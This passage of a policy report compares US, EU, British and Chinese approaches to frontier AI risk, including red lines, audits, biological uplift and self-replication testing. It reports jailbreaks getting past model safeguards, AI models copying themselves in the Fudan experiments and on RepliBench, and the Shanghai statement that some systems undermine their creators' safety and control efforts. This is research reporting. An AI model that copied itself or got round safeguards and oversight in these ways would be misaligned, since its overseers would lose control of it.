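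The accord covers more than the June order. It addresses biological and chemical weapons, and its promise about unintended break-ins covers a modest form of loss of control. It also applies during training, when a model can already do damage.

The design resembles a financial audit, except that the accord sets no common rules for auditors. It names no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The signatories only promise to meet and develop standards. One company's auditor could spend months trying to make a model misbehave while another's only reviewed paperwork, and both companies would have complied.

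The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The signatories conceded that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

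Trump then put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force whose members include Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards and a first review by each board committee are due by 31 January 2027. Until the auditors report, nobody can say whether the accord has changed how the companies work.

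### Trump at APEC and Bessent in New York

Trump gave his clearest statement on international rules to leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC) in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, according to News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

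Nine days earlier, Bessent had sounded quite different in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks. He said the new dialogue with China should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions, since American and Chinese interests would not always coincide.

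The two speeches can be reconciled. Bessent proposed that the two governments exchange information, with each free to use it as it likes, while Trump rejected rules that would bind the United States from outside. On this view, Washington can warn Beijing about a dangerous incident and compare testing methods with it, but would not accept a joint limit on what American companies build. The Straits Times reports that Trump, after agreeing to the incident channel in September, was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

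Many American politicians reject the administration's position. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reported. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. This law is the part of American policy that most resembles Europe's, and a Chinese negotiator who dealt only with the White House would miss it.

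### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU reasons that a company that delays a model for safety tests loses customers to one that doesn't, so even well-meaning companies will test less than they should. A law that binds all of them removes that disadvantage. It also applies equally to Chinese, American and French developers selling in Europe. Washington objects that the law will slow the industry, and Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill it just as it was taking off.

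The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of Biden's reporting threshold. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

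Because these duties are short and general, independent experts drew up a Code of Practice that explains how companies can meet them. The European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still meet the duties and show compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

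That chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must examine:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack, or makes an attack much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
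- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion or deception.

A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, in which it defines levels of risk and its response when a model reaches each one. It then tests each model against those levels. If the risk is unacceptable, it has to add safeguards or hold the model back. It normally brings in outside evaluators, reports on the model to the Commission's AI Office around the time of release, and monitors it for problems afterwards.

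Most of this comes from the frontier safety policies that companies had already written. The EU's main addition is a regulator, the Commission, which can demand information, test a model itself, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. From August 2026 the Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The companies still set their own thresholds, so the system depends on the AI Office having enough expertise to challenge thresholds that are too lenient. The duties apply to models placed on the European market, so they largely do not cover a model that a laboratory in California or Hangzhou keeps for its own research. China's Interim Measures would not cover such a model either. The Act also does not apply to military or national security uses.

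### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute is part of the government's science and technology department, and its staff test models for dangerous abilities and study how well safeguards work. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and directed it towards threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. Ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

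The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before its release in late 2024, although Anthropic had no legal obligation to let them. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. They also tested its safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training, and found that they could routinely get past the safeguards.

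The argument for this approach is that a government should be able to measure a danger before it makes rules about it. Laws written in 2023 would have aimed at chatbots, while much of the concern in 2026 is about agents. An institute with skilled staff can change its tests in weeks, and companies have a reason to cooperate because they learn about flaws they missed. But companies with something to hide have the least reason to take part. The institute also sees only what companies choose to show it, on their timetable, and cannot stop a release.

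Ministers seemed to recognise this in July 2024, when the new Labour government promised legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. Britain has meanwhile moved closer to Washington on protecting technology. On 15 November 2026 it joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on sensitive technologies and trusted supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Neither China nor the EU signed.

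### Whether Brussels stands nearer to Beijing

| | United States (federal) | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on frontier developers | Voluntary testing and audits | Binding | Voluntary testing | Binding for public services, mostly about content |
| Power to keep a model off the market | None under the June order or the accord | Commission can require withdrawal | None specific to AI | Regulator can refuse registration |
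| Weapons and loss of control | In the voluntary accord, with loss of control only as unintended hacking | In the Code, under binding general duties | In the institute's tests | In guidance |
| Global rules | Opposed | Supported, through the UN and other bodies | Prefers scientific cooperation and summits | Supported, with the UN as main channel |

The EU is closer to China than to the United States on binding rules and the UN. The EU and China both think a government should be able to keep a dangerous model off the market. Both supported the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue on AI, whereas Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

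EU and Chinese rules are least alike on frontier risk. The EU's binding duties cover weapons and loss of control, which China leaves to guidance. China goes further in one respect, because it requires registration before launch and the EU does not.

China and the EU differ most on content. In practice, China's requirement to uphold core socialist values means that a model must not contradict the party on sensitive subjects. The EU's Code defines harmful manipulation by its method, such as deception aimed at a large population, and leaves a model free to criticise the Commission, though the category may sound similar to the "cognitive warfare" in TC260's framework. American officials are not entirely persuaded by such distinctions and have called the EU's rules for online platforms censorship. They have their own concerns about content, and the White House memorandum forbids security agencies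 to use AI to censor speech or to embed ideological bias.

The EU also limits AI to protect people's rights. The AI Act bans social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse for it, and allows police to use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow circumstances. In September 2024 the EU, Britain and the United States, then under the Biden administration, signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. China is not a party to the treaty and could hardly accept the rules that the three worked on together.

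The regulators also differ, though the difference is less clear-cut. The AI Office is part of the Commission, a political body, so it isn't independent in the way a central bank is. But a company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, and the European Parliament can question the officials responsible. China's Cyberspace Administration shares its staff with a Communist Party commission, and no court is likely to overrule it on a matter the party cares about. A developer in China therefore has much less protection if the regulator uses a safety rule for a political purpose.

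### European exchanges with China

France has gone furthest in a joint text with China. During Xi's visit to Paris in May 2024, he and President Emmanuel Macron issued a declaration on AI and global governance, in which they promised to promote safe and trustworthy AI and to cooperate on its international governance. China also agreed to take part in the summit that France held the following February. The two governments agreed on the wording, and perhaps on some of its meaning, but the declaration created no test or procedure that either side could check.

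The EU has had less contact with China on AI. Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová discussed AI with Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing in Beijing in September 2023, as part of a regular dialogue on digital policy. When EU and Chinese leaders met in Beijing in July 2025, they issued a joint statement on climate but none on AI.

Britain's best-documented contacts with China on frontier risk have been multilateral. It invited China to the Bletchley summit despite objections at home, and China nominated an expert to advise on the international scientific report that Britain commissioned afterwards.

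None of these exchanges has produced a practical arrangement like the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026. The Trump administration is the most hostile to global rules, yet it has gone further with Beijing on a concrete measure than the Europeans who support them. The most likely reason is that the best models are American and Chinese, so warnings about them are most useful between Washington and Beijing.

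## Red lines for self-replicating AI and help with weapons

The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 carries warnings about incidents that have already happened. Red lines are meant to work earlier, by stopping anyone from building a dangerous system. Chinese and Western scientists have jointly signed on to such red lines since 2024. Their governments have not, although some of the signatories advise them.

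### What a red line needs

A red line needs a defined behaviour, a test that can detect it, a threshold that marks when a system has gone too far, and a consequence. With a speed limit, the behaviour is driving fast, the test is a radar gun, the threshold is the number on the sign, and the consequence is a fine.

Most proposed red lines for AI define the forbidden behaviour and little else. Almost everyone would agree that AI must not help people make biological weapons, but even a biology textbook gives some help. Someone has to decide how much help is too much, how to measure it, and whether a developer whose model exceeds the limit must add safeguards, delay the release or stop training. Until then, two governments can endorse the same red line without noticing that they disagree about what it requires.

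### What the scientists signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023. The conveners were Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of computing's Turing Award, with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, also of Tsinghua. They met again in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed five lines, which appear in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

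- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, which includes building new systems as able as itself
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
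- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

The Chinese signatories included Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, also signed, according to IDAIS. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton were among the Western signatories.

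Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave the thresholds undefined. It is hard to tell, for example, whether the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 crossed the line on cyberattacks. They acted on their own, but nobody had agreed how large a loss counts as serious. The signatories knew that the thresholds still needed defining, and called for tests before there was a real risk of a system crossing the lines. They wanted developers to have to prove that their systems would not cross them. They also wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs, and countries to get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard.

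In Venice in September 2024, the group added early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that suggest a model is close to a red line. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), a model below the threshold would need only limited testing. Above it, the developer would have to present a safety case, a reasoned and quantified argument that would convince other scientists that the system is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trains the model further or releases it.

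Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie of Zhipu both signed the Venice statement. Zhipu is now working on a fully autonomous learning system. Such a system might cross the Beijing red line on self-improvement, depending on what counts as human approval. The Beijing text could be read as requiring an engineer to approve every change, or only to approve the whole project once at the start.

The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai dealt with deception. The signatories wrote that some current systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that their earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future. The signatories also called for red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around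 the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at the state-linked CAICT, among the signatories.

The latest meeting, in London in April 2026, turned to misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names all four founders as signatories. The signatories warned that within a year people with very few resources would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states used to have. They asked governments and developers to jointly set thresholds for cyber ability and fix them in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". A model that crossed a threshold would be tested before release and possibly delayed. For biology, they proposed tiers of oversight like laboratory biosafety levels.

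Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the declaration in both English and Chinese. The English version calls on leading countries to develop "domestic capacity" to test models. The Chinese version uses *zizhu* ("independent"), a word Beijing also uses for home-grown technology. The request is the same in both, but a Chinese official could more easily read the Chinese version as an argument for self-reliance.

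The closer the signatories are to the government, the more their signatures indicate about Beijing's position. Fu, Yao and Xue all have leading roles in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. The association's exact relationship to the state is unclear, although an official of China's planning agency said publicly in 2025 that its founders had government support. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account of the Beijing meeting, reports that senior Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm about the red lines. It doesn't name the officials, and no ministry has since adopted the list.

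### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched a broader appeal at the United Nations, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable red lines with strong enforcement. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it.

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi signed from China. The Chinese organisations that signed are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai, as Zhipu is known abroad. Z.ai is the only major model developer on either side to have signed as a company. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent did not sign, and neither did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, though OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub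 Pachocki, and Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals.

The call's organisers offer examples of red lines but do not ask signatories to endorse any particular one. Some examples concern the behaviour of AI systems, such as copying themselves without permission. Others concern how people use AI, such as for mass surveillance or to make the decision to launch nuclear weapons. This made the call easier to sign, because a Chinese scholar and a European human rights campaigner can both support it without agreeing on whether a particular police system in China counts as mass surveillance.

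The organisers have since held workshops with officials from the EU, Britain, Japan, India and other countries, but list none from the US or China. They also count Vice President Vance among the leaders who have supported binding international guardrails. That is hard to reconcile with his warning in Paris against excessive regulation and his praise for voluntary measures at the launch of the White House accord. After Trump's speech to APEC in November, an agreement by the end of the year looks almost impossible.

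The call may still matter in Beijing. Xiaomeng Lu argued in the DigiChina forum that as Chinese models catch up, China's leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they share the concerns of people like the signatories, especially in markets where China hopes to sell.

### Biological uplift under two frameworks

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It applies an idea from the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, that safety should improve in step with capability. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, AI research that escapes human control, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems.

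Each danger has a yellow line and a red line. When a model approaches the yellow line, its developer is supposed to add protection and oversight before going further. A model that crosses the red line may face limits on its release or further development. The leading Western companies' policies have much the same structure. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two levels, "High" and "Critical".

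| | Shanghai framework | OpenAI, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Makes it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents | High: helps people with basic training make known biological threats. Critical: helps experts make new and highly dangerous ones |
| Test | Includes question sets on hazardous biology and laboratory research | Question sets, expert testing and other evidence |
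| Threshold | Test results place a model below the yellow line, between the lines or above the red line | The company's judgement of all the evidence |
| Consequence | Yellow: more protection. Red: possible limits on development or release | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |

A model that answers questions about laboratory work better than most biologists would probably come close to the Shanghai framework's yellow line, and its developer should then strengthen its protections. But a good score shows only what the model knows, not how much it would help someone make a weapon, because an expert may gain little from it and a beginner may not know what to ask.

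Anthropic tried to measure the uplift itself before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the company's system card (its report on a model's tests and risks), people without expertise had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, and others also had the model. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold, so it released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

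The trial tests for real danger more directly than a question set does, but a person with a written plan would still have much to do before they had a weapon. The scientists in London noted that, as of mid-2025, AI could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. Newer models may help with more.

The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI applied their framework to 18 models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and found none above a red line. They could not rule out that most of the models had already passed the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons, and said that this needed closer study. At about the same time, American evaluators could also no longer show that leading models were safely below the first threshold.

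The larger difference is in who each document applies to. The Shanghai framework is a voluntary model for other developers, while OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their policies for themselves. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to follow the policies they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Companies still write their own limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of their safety policies against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Under many policies, a company only "may consider" steps such as a pause. Several policies compare a model's risk with that of competitors' models, so standards could fall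 across the industry. The scores reflect only written policies, judged by a demanding standard, and a careful company may do more than it promises. But Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without explaining why. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor.

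### Tests of self-replication

For an AI model, self-replication means starting a separate working copy of itself. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, led by Pan Xudong, reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two models could already do this. They gave software tools to two openly available models with about 70 billion parameters each, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and told them to copy themselves. The Llama system succeeded in five of ten attempts and the Qwen system in nine of ten. A few months later the team tested 32 systems and reported that 11 could copy themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

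The experiments show that quite ordinary models could carry out the technical steps without help. They provide much less evidence about an AI that escapes, because the researchers gave the models their task and a suitable computer, and the models did not have to break through security, pay for computing power or hide from anyone. They were also open-weight models, which anyone can already download and copy. The wording of the Beijing statement leaves it unclear whether the models crossed the line, because people had approved the experiment.

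Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on those missing steps. *RepliBench* (2025) divides replication into obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's parameters, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping the copy running. It tests these abilities with 20 groups of tasks. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the groups, but on only 9 when just the hardest version of each task was counted. It struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves in the real world.

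The Fudan team found that models had crossed the red line, while the British team, testing a stronger model, found no credible threat. The Shanghai laboratory's report, which appeared after both, put most models below the yellow line on self-replication and a few reasoning models above it. These results don't contradict each other, because each team tested for something different. The Fudan team tested whether a model can copy itself when it faces no obstacles, and the British team tested whether it could do so against the obstacles it would meet outside a laboratory. The Fudan test is more useful to a regulator who wants an early warning, but the British test is the better guide to when to stop a release.

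The reassuring part of the British result is out of date, because the institute reported at the end of 2025 that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years. Even a model that passes every test may never try to copy itself unless told to. Pan and Anthropic's Bowman signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025, so researchers who test these abilities in both countries at least know each other's work.

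### What Chinese companies have pledged

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, they promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including with red teams (people who try to make a system misbehave) and checks on whether the models follow their developers' intentions.

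A revised version followed in July 2025. The companies now promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to pay more attention to misuse in high-risk situations, but the text did not explain what those risks were. It also dropped an earlier mention of agents and robots. Five more companies signed, none of them a leading developer of frontier models: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms firm ZTE, and the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin.

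There is little published evidence that the companies keep these promises. CAICT collected 43 examples of companies putting them into practice, but Concordia AI found the examples rather generic, with little detail about individual firms. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Zhipu promised to set out the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. Neither Zhipu nor any other Chinese developer is among the twelve companies whose policies Stelling and colleagues scored.

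Government-linked testers have published more. In November 2025 CAICT reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two of them high risk. It was concerned partly with how often people without professional skills could use a model to produce complete attack code. This tests uplift, unlike the earlier CAICT benchmark, which grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling. A foreign government still cannot tell from any of this whether a particular Chinese company would hold back a dangerous model.

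### The case for changing response levels

Some Chinese experts doubt that fixed lines are the right goal. In September 2026 Liu Chong, a scholar at a state-linked institute in Beijing, argued for response levels that change with the situation instead. His view does not commit the government, but it fits how Chinese regulators already work, since TC260 grades both risks and incidents by severity.

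The Fudan experiment gives this approach some support. If governments had signed the Beijing lines as a treaty with an automatic ban, the December 2024 announcement might have obliged them to stop work on two fairly modest models that threatened nobody. A red line based on an ability can become outdated, because better defences can make the ability less dangerous and new tools can make a lower level of it more dangerous. A government that expects this may refuse to agree to a fixed line, or agree to it and then ignore it.

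Levels also allow responses between doing nothing and stopping everything. The Western scientists who signed with Chinese colleagues have also moved toward this approach. The delays they proposed in London need not be permanent, and their tiers for biology resemble Liu's levels more than the absolute prohibitions of Beijing.

Risk levels that can be revised can also be lowered under pressure. Companies have already weakened their own policies under competition, and governments in a race would feel the same pressure. If Beijing moved a model down a level during a crisis, Washington could not easily tell whether the reassessment was honest or an excuse. A fixed red line is cruder, but each side can see when the other has crossed it. A system of levels also needs a top level at which the developer has to stop, which is effectively a red line.

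The red line "no AI should copy itself without permission" will mean much the same in ten years, but the meaning of "no AI should substantially help with weapons" depends on what people can already do without AI. Negotiators could make the first line permanent and review the second on a schedule, changing it only if both sides consent. The Shanghai framework is already close to this, with yellow lines for early action set below the red lines that mark the limit.

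Neither approach removes the politics. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere could decide together which abilities to test and how outsiders might check a system without seeing trade secrets. She thinks it naive to expect such checks to remove politics entirely, and gives the examples of where red lines are placed and where test data comes from. Any proposal to change one of Liu's levels would raise the same dispute.

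### Scientists and governments on the four levels

The scientists have reached the first level, using the same words, and most of the second. They wrote the statements together at their meetings, and the Chinese and English versions of the London text match closely. They lack a common threshold, as the different verdicts on self-replication show. They have reached part of the third level, because the laboratory in Shanghai tests for the same dangers as Western companies and uses a similar system of warnings. They cannot reach the fourth by themselves, because a scientist in Beijing has no right to inspect a laboratory in San Francisco.

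Neither the American nor the Chinese government has told the other that a model must not be released if it could copy itself or help a beginner make a pathogen. Both signed the Bletchley declaration, which expresses concern about misuse and loss of control but prohibits nothing. Each has since put related language into its own documents, China in TC260's framework and the United States in the White House accord.

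Britain only tests models for these dangers. The EU has come closest to an enforceable red line, because companies set risk levels under its Code and the Commission can order a dangerous model off the market. China's internet regulator could make crossing the Shanghai laboratory's red lines grounds for refusing to register a model, but so far no Chinese rule requires this.

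## Preventing biological, chemical and cyber attacks

Neither government has accepted a red line on weapons, but both want to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and criminals. This is the easiest part of frontier risk for them to agree on. An engineered disease released in one country would soon reach the other, and neither military relies on terrorists to win a war. Each government can stop them without giving up anything it could use against the other, whereas limits on chips or military AI would require both to give up something they value.

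*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that after the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent announced a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) quotes the Chinese account of the September summit in Washington, in which the two countries would "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". In the American account, they would exchange views on risks and benefits.

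In October China's commerce ministry proposed limits on AI exports. A spokesperson justified them by citing the danger that non-state actors would attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Chinese officials usually talk about misuse in general or attacks on infrastructure, as Guo Jiakun did in September even when a reporter asked about biological weapons.

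### Laboratories, DNA orders and AI models

To make a biological weapon, a person needs knowledge, living material and somewhere to work. AI mainly affects the knowledge. Governments have long controlled the other two, and Chinese and Western rules on them look fairly similar. Under China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, only organisations may do high-risk biotechnology research, and they need official approval. Buyers must register listed equipment and biological agents so that officials can trace these items, which private individuals may not hold. American laboratories must also register before they keep the most dangerous pathogens and toxins.

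Synthetic DNA is a newer problem. Laboratories order it from commercial suppliers, and careful suppliers compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening works whichever AI model the buyer has consulted, even one that runs on the buyer's own computer. China's Biosecurity Law does not specifically require suppliers to screen DNA orders, but GenScript, a large supplier with its main operations in Nanjing, belongs to an international group of companies that do so voluntarily.

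| | China | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogens | Approval for high-risk work; tracing of listed agents | Registration to hold listed agents | National laws, with common rules on worker safety | Holders of listed agents must notify the government |
| Synthetic DNA | Voluntary screening by some suppliers | Action Plan would make screening a condition of federal research money | Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 |
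| Testing AI models for help with weapons | Guidance | Voluntary federally; California enforces companies' own policies | Binding for the most capable models | Voluntary tests by a government institute |
| What models must refuse | Recommended refusal rate, mainly for political and discriminatory content | Companies decide | Companies decide, within their safety frameworks | Companies decide |

In the first version of its safety framework, TC260 advised developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. Its emergency guidelines of September 2025 recommend automatic monitoring of user inputs and model outputs, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Western companies and regulators rely more on testing finished models and adding filters if the tests find dangerous capabilities.

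Both approaches have weaknesses. Removing dangerous data from training is cheap, and it gives some protection even in open-weight models, where users can strip out refusals. But a capable model may infer the missing information from ordinary biology, and the developer won't know without testing it. Tests are expensive, and companies mostly run their own.

The strictest American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 explicitly covers AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

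### What the models answer

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and working out why experiments had failed. UK AISI found that models first matched the experts on the open-ended questions in 2024 and later exceeded them by up to 60%.

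Whether a model will share dangerous knowledge depends heavily on who made it. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, sent ten commercial models hundreds of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to 96% for Mistral Small, and depended partly on the wording of the request. The median across the models was 71.3% for chemistry and 65.7% for biology. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security company with a commercial interest in alarming results, and an unsafe answer is not necessarily correct or useful. But the model with the highest share of unsafe answers came from France, so lax safeguards are not specific to Chinese models.

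*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is the clearest comparison of American and Chinese models. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether a model answered and how fully, but not whether the answer was correct.

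CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without extra filters, as someone who had downloaded them would. That is a fair test of what a criminal could get, but Z.ai's own online service might refuse more requests.

Safeguards on Chinese models show signs of improvement. In September 2025 CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. In a later test, GLM-5.2 withstood public jailbreaks moderately well, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The tests were not identical, however, and a user who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its safeguards.

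In September 2026 Anthropic documented the first cases of people using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to *Trump-Xi Summit*, a commentary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation. In one case Claude gave the user information because the request was about weakening a pathogen, which is also done to make vaccines. Anthropic banned the accounts and reported them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer can do this only while it runs the model itself, so the developer of GLM-5.2 would not have seen the same questions if they had been put to a downloaded copy.

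### Political content and mass casualties

China's basic security standard for generative AI is a good guide to what its regulators worry about most. It requires a provider to prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. The questions must cover discrimination and violations of core socialist values. The second category includes promoting terrorism, but neither category covers a technical question about a pathogen.

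Companies focus on what the regulator checks. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. That pattern would make sense for controlling what people in China read, but not for guarding against weapons, because instructions for nerve gas are dangerous in any language.

Courts in the United States would probably strike down a law restricting the political opinions a chatbot could express, so American policy concentrates on harms that almost nobody defends, such as mass killing. The companies' safety policies, and the EU Code that draws on them, took the same approach. In China, the Communist Party regards public opinion as a matter of state security, and the Cyberspace Administration was already policing online content before chatbots existed.

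China's disaster planners are closer to the Western view than its content regulators are. In February 2025, the government's new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies* defines an AI catastrophe as one with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and notes that this matches both the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and the definition in California's law.

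China's internet regulator now requires behavioural controls, traceable models, safety tests and protection against loss of control, according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Their list has nothing specific on biological or chemical weapons, and they note that China has no specialised central body like CAISI to run such tests. Chinese and Western priorities are converging, but more slowly on biology than on hacking. Chinese officials already fear social instability, which a cyberattack on a power grid would cause, so they can take hacking seriously without changing their priorities.

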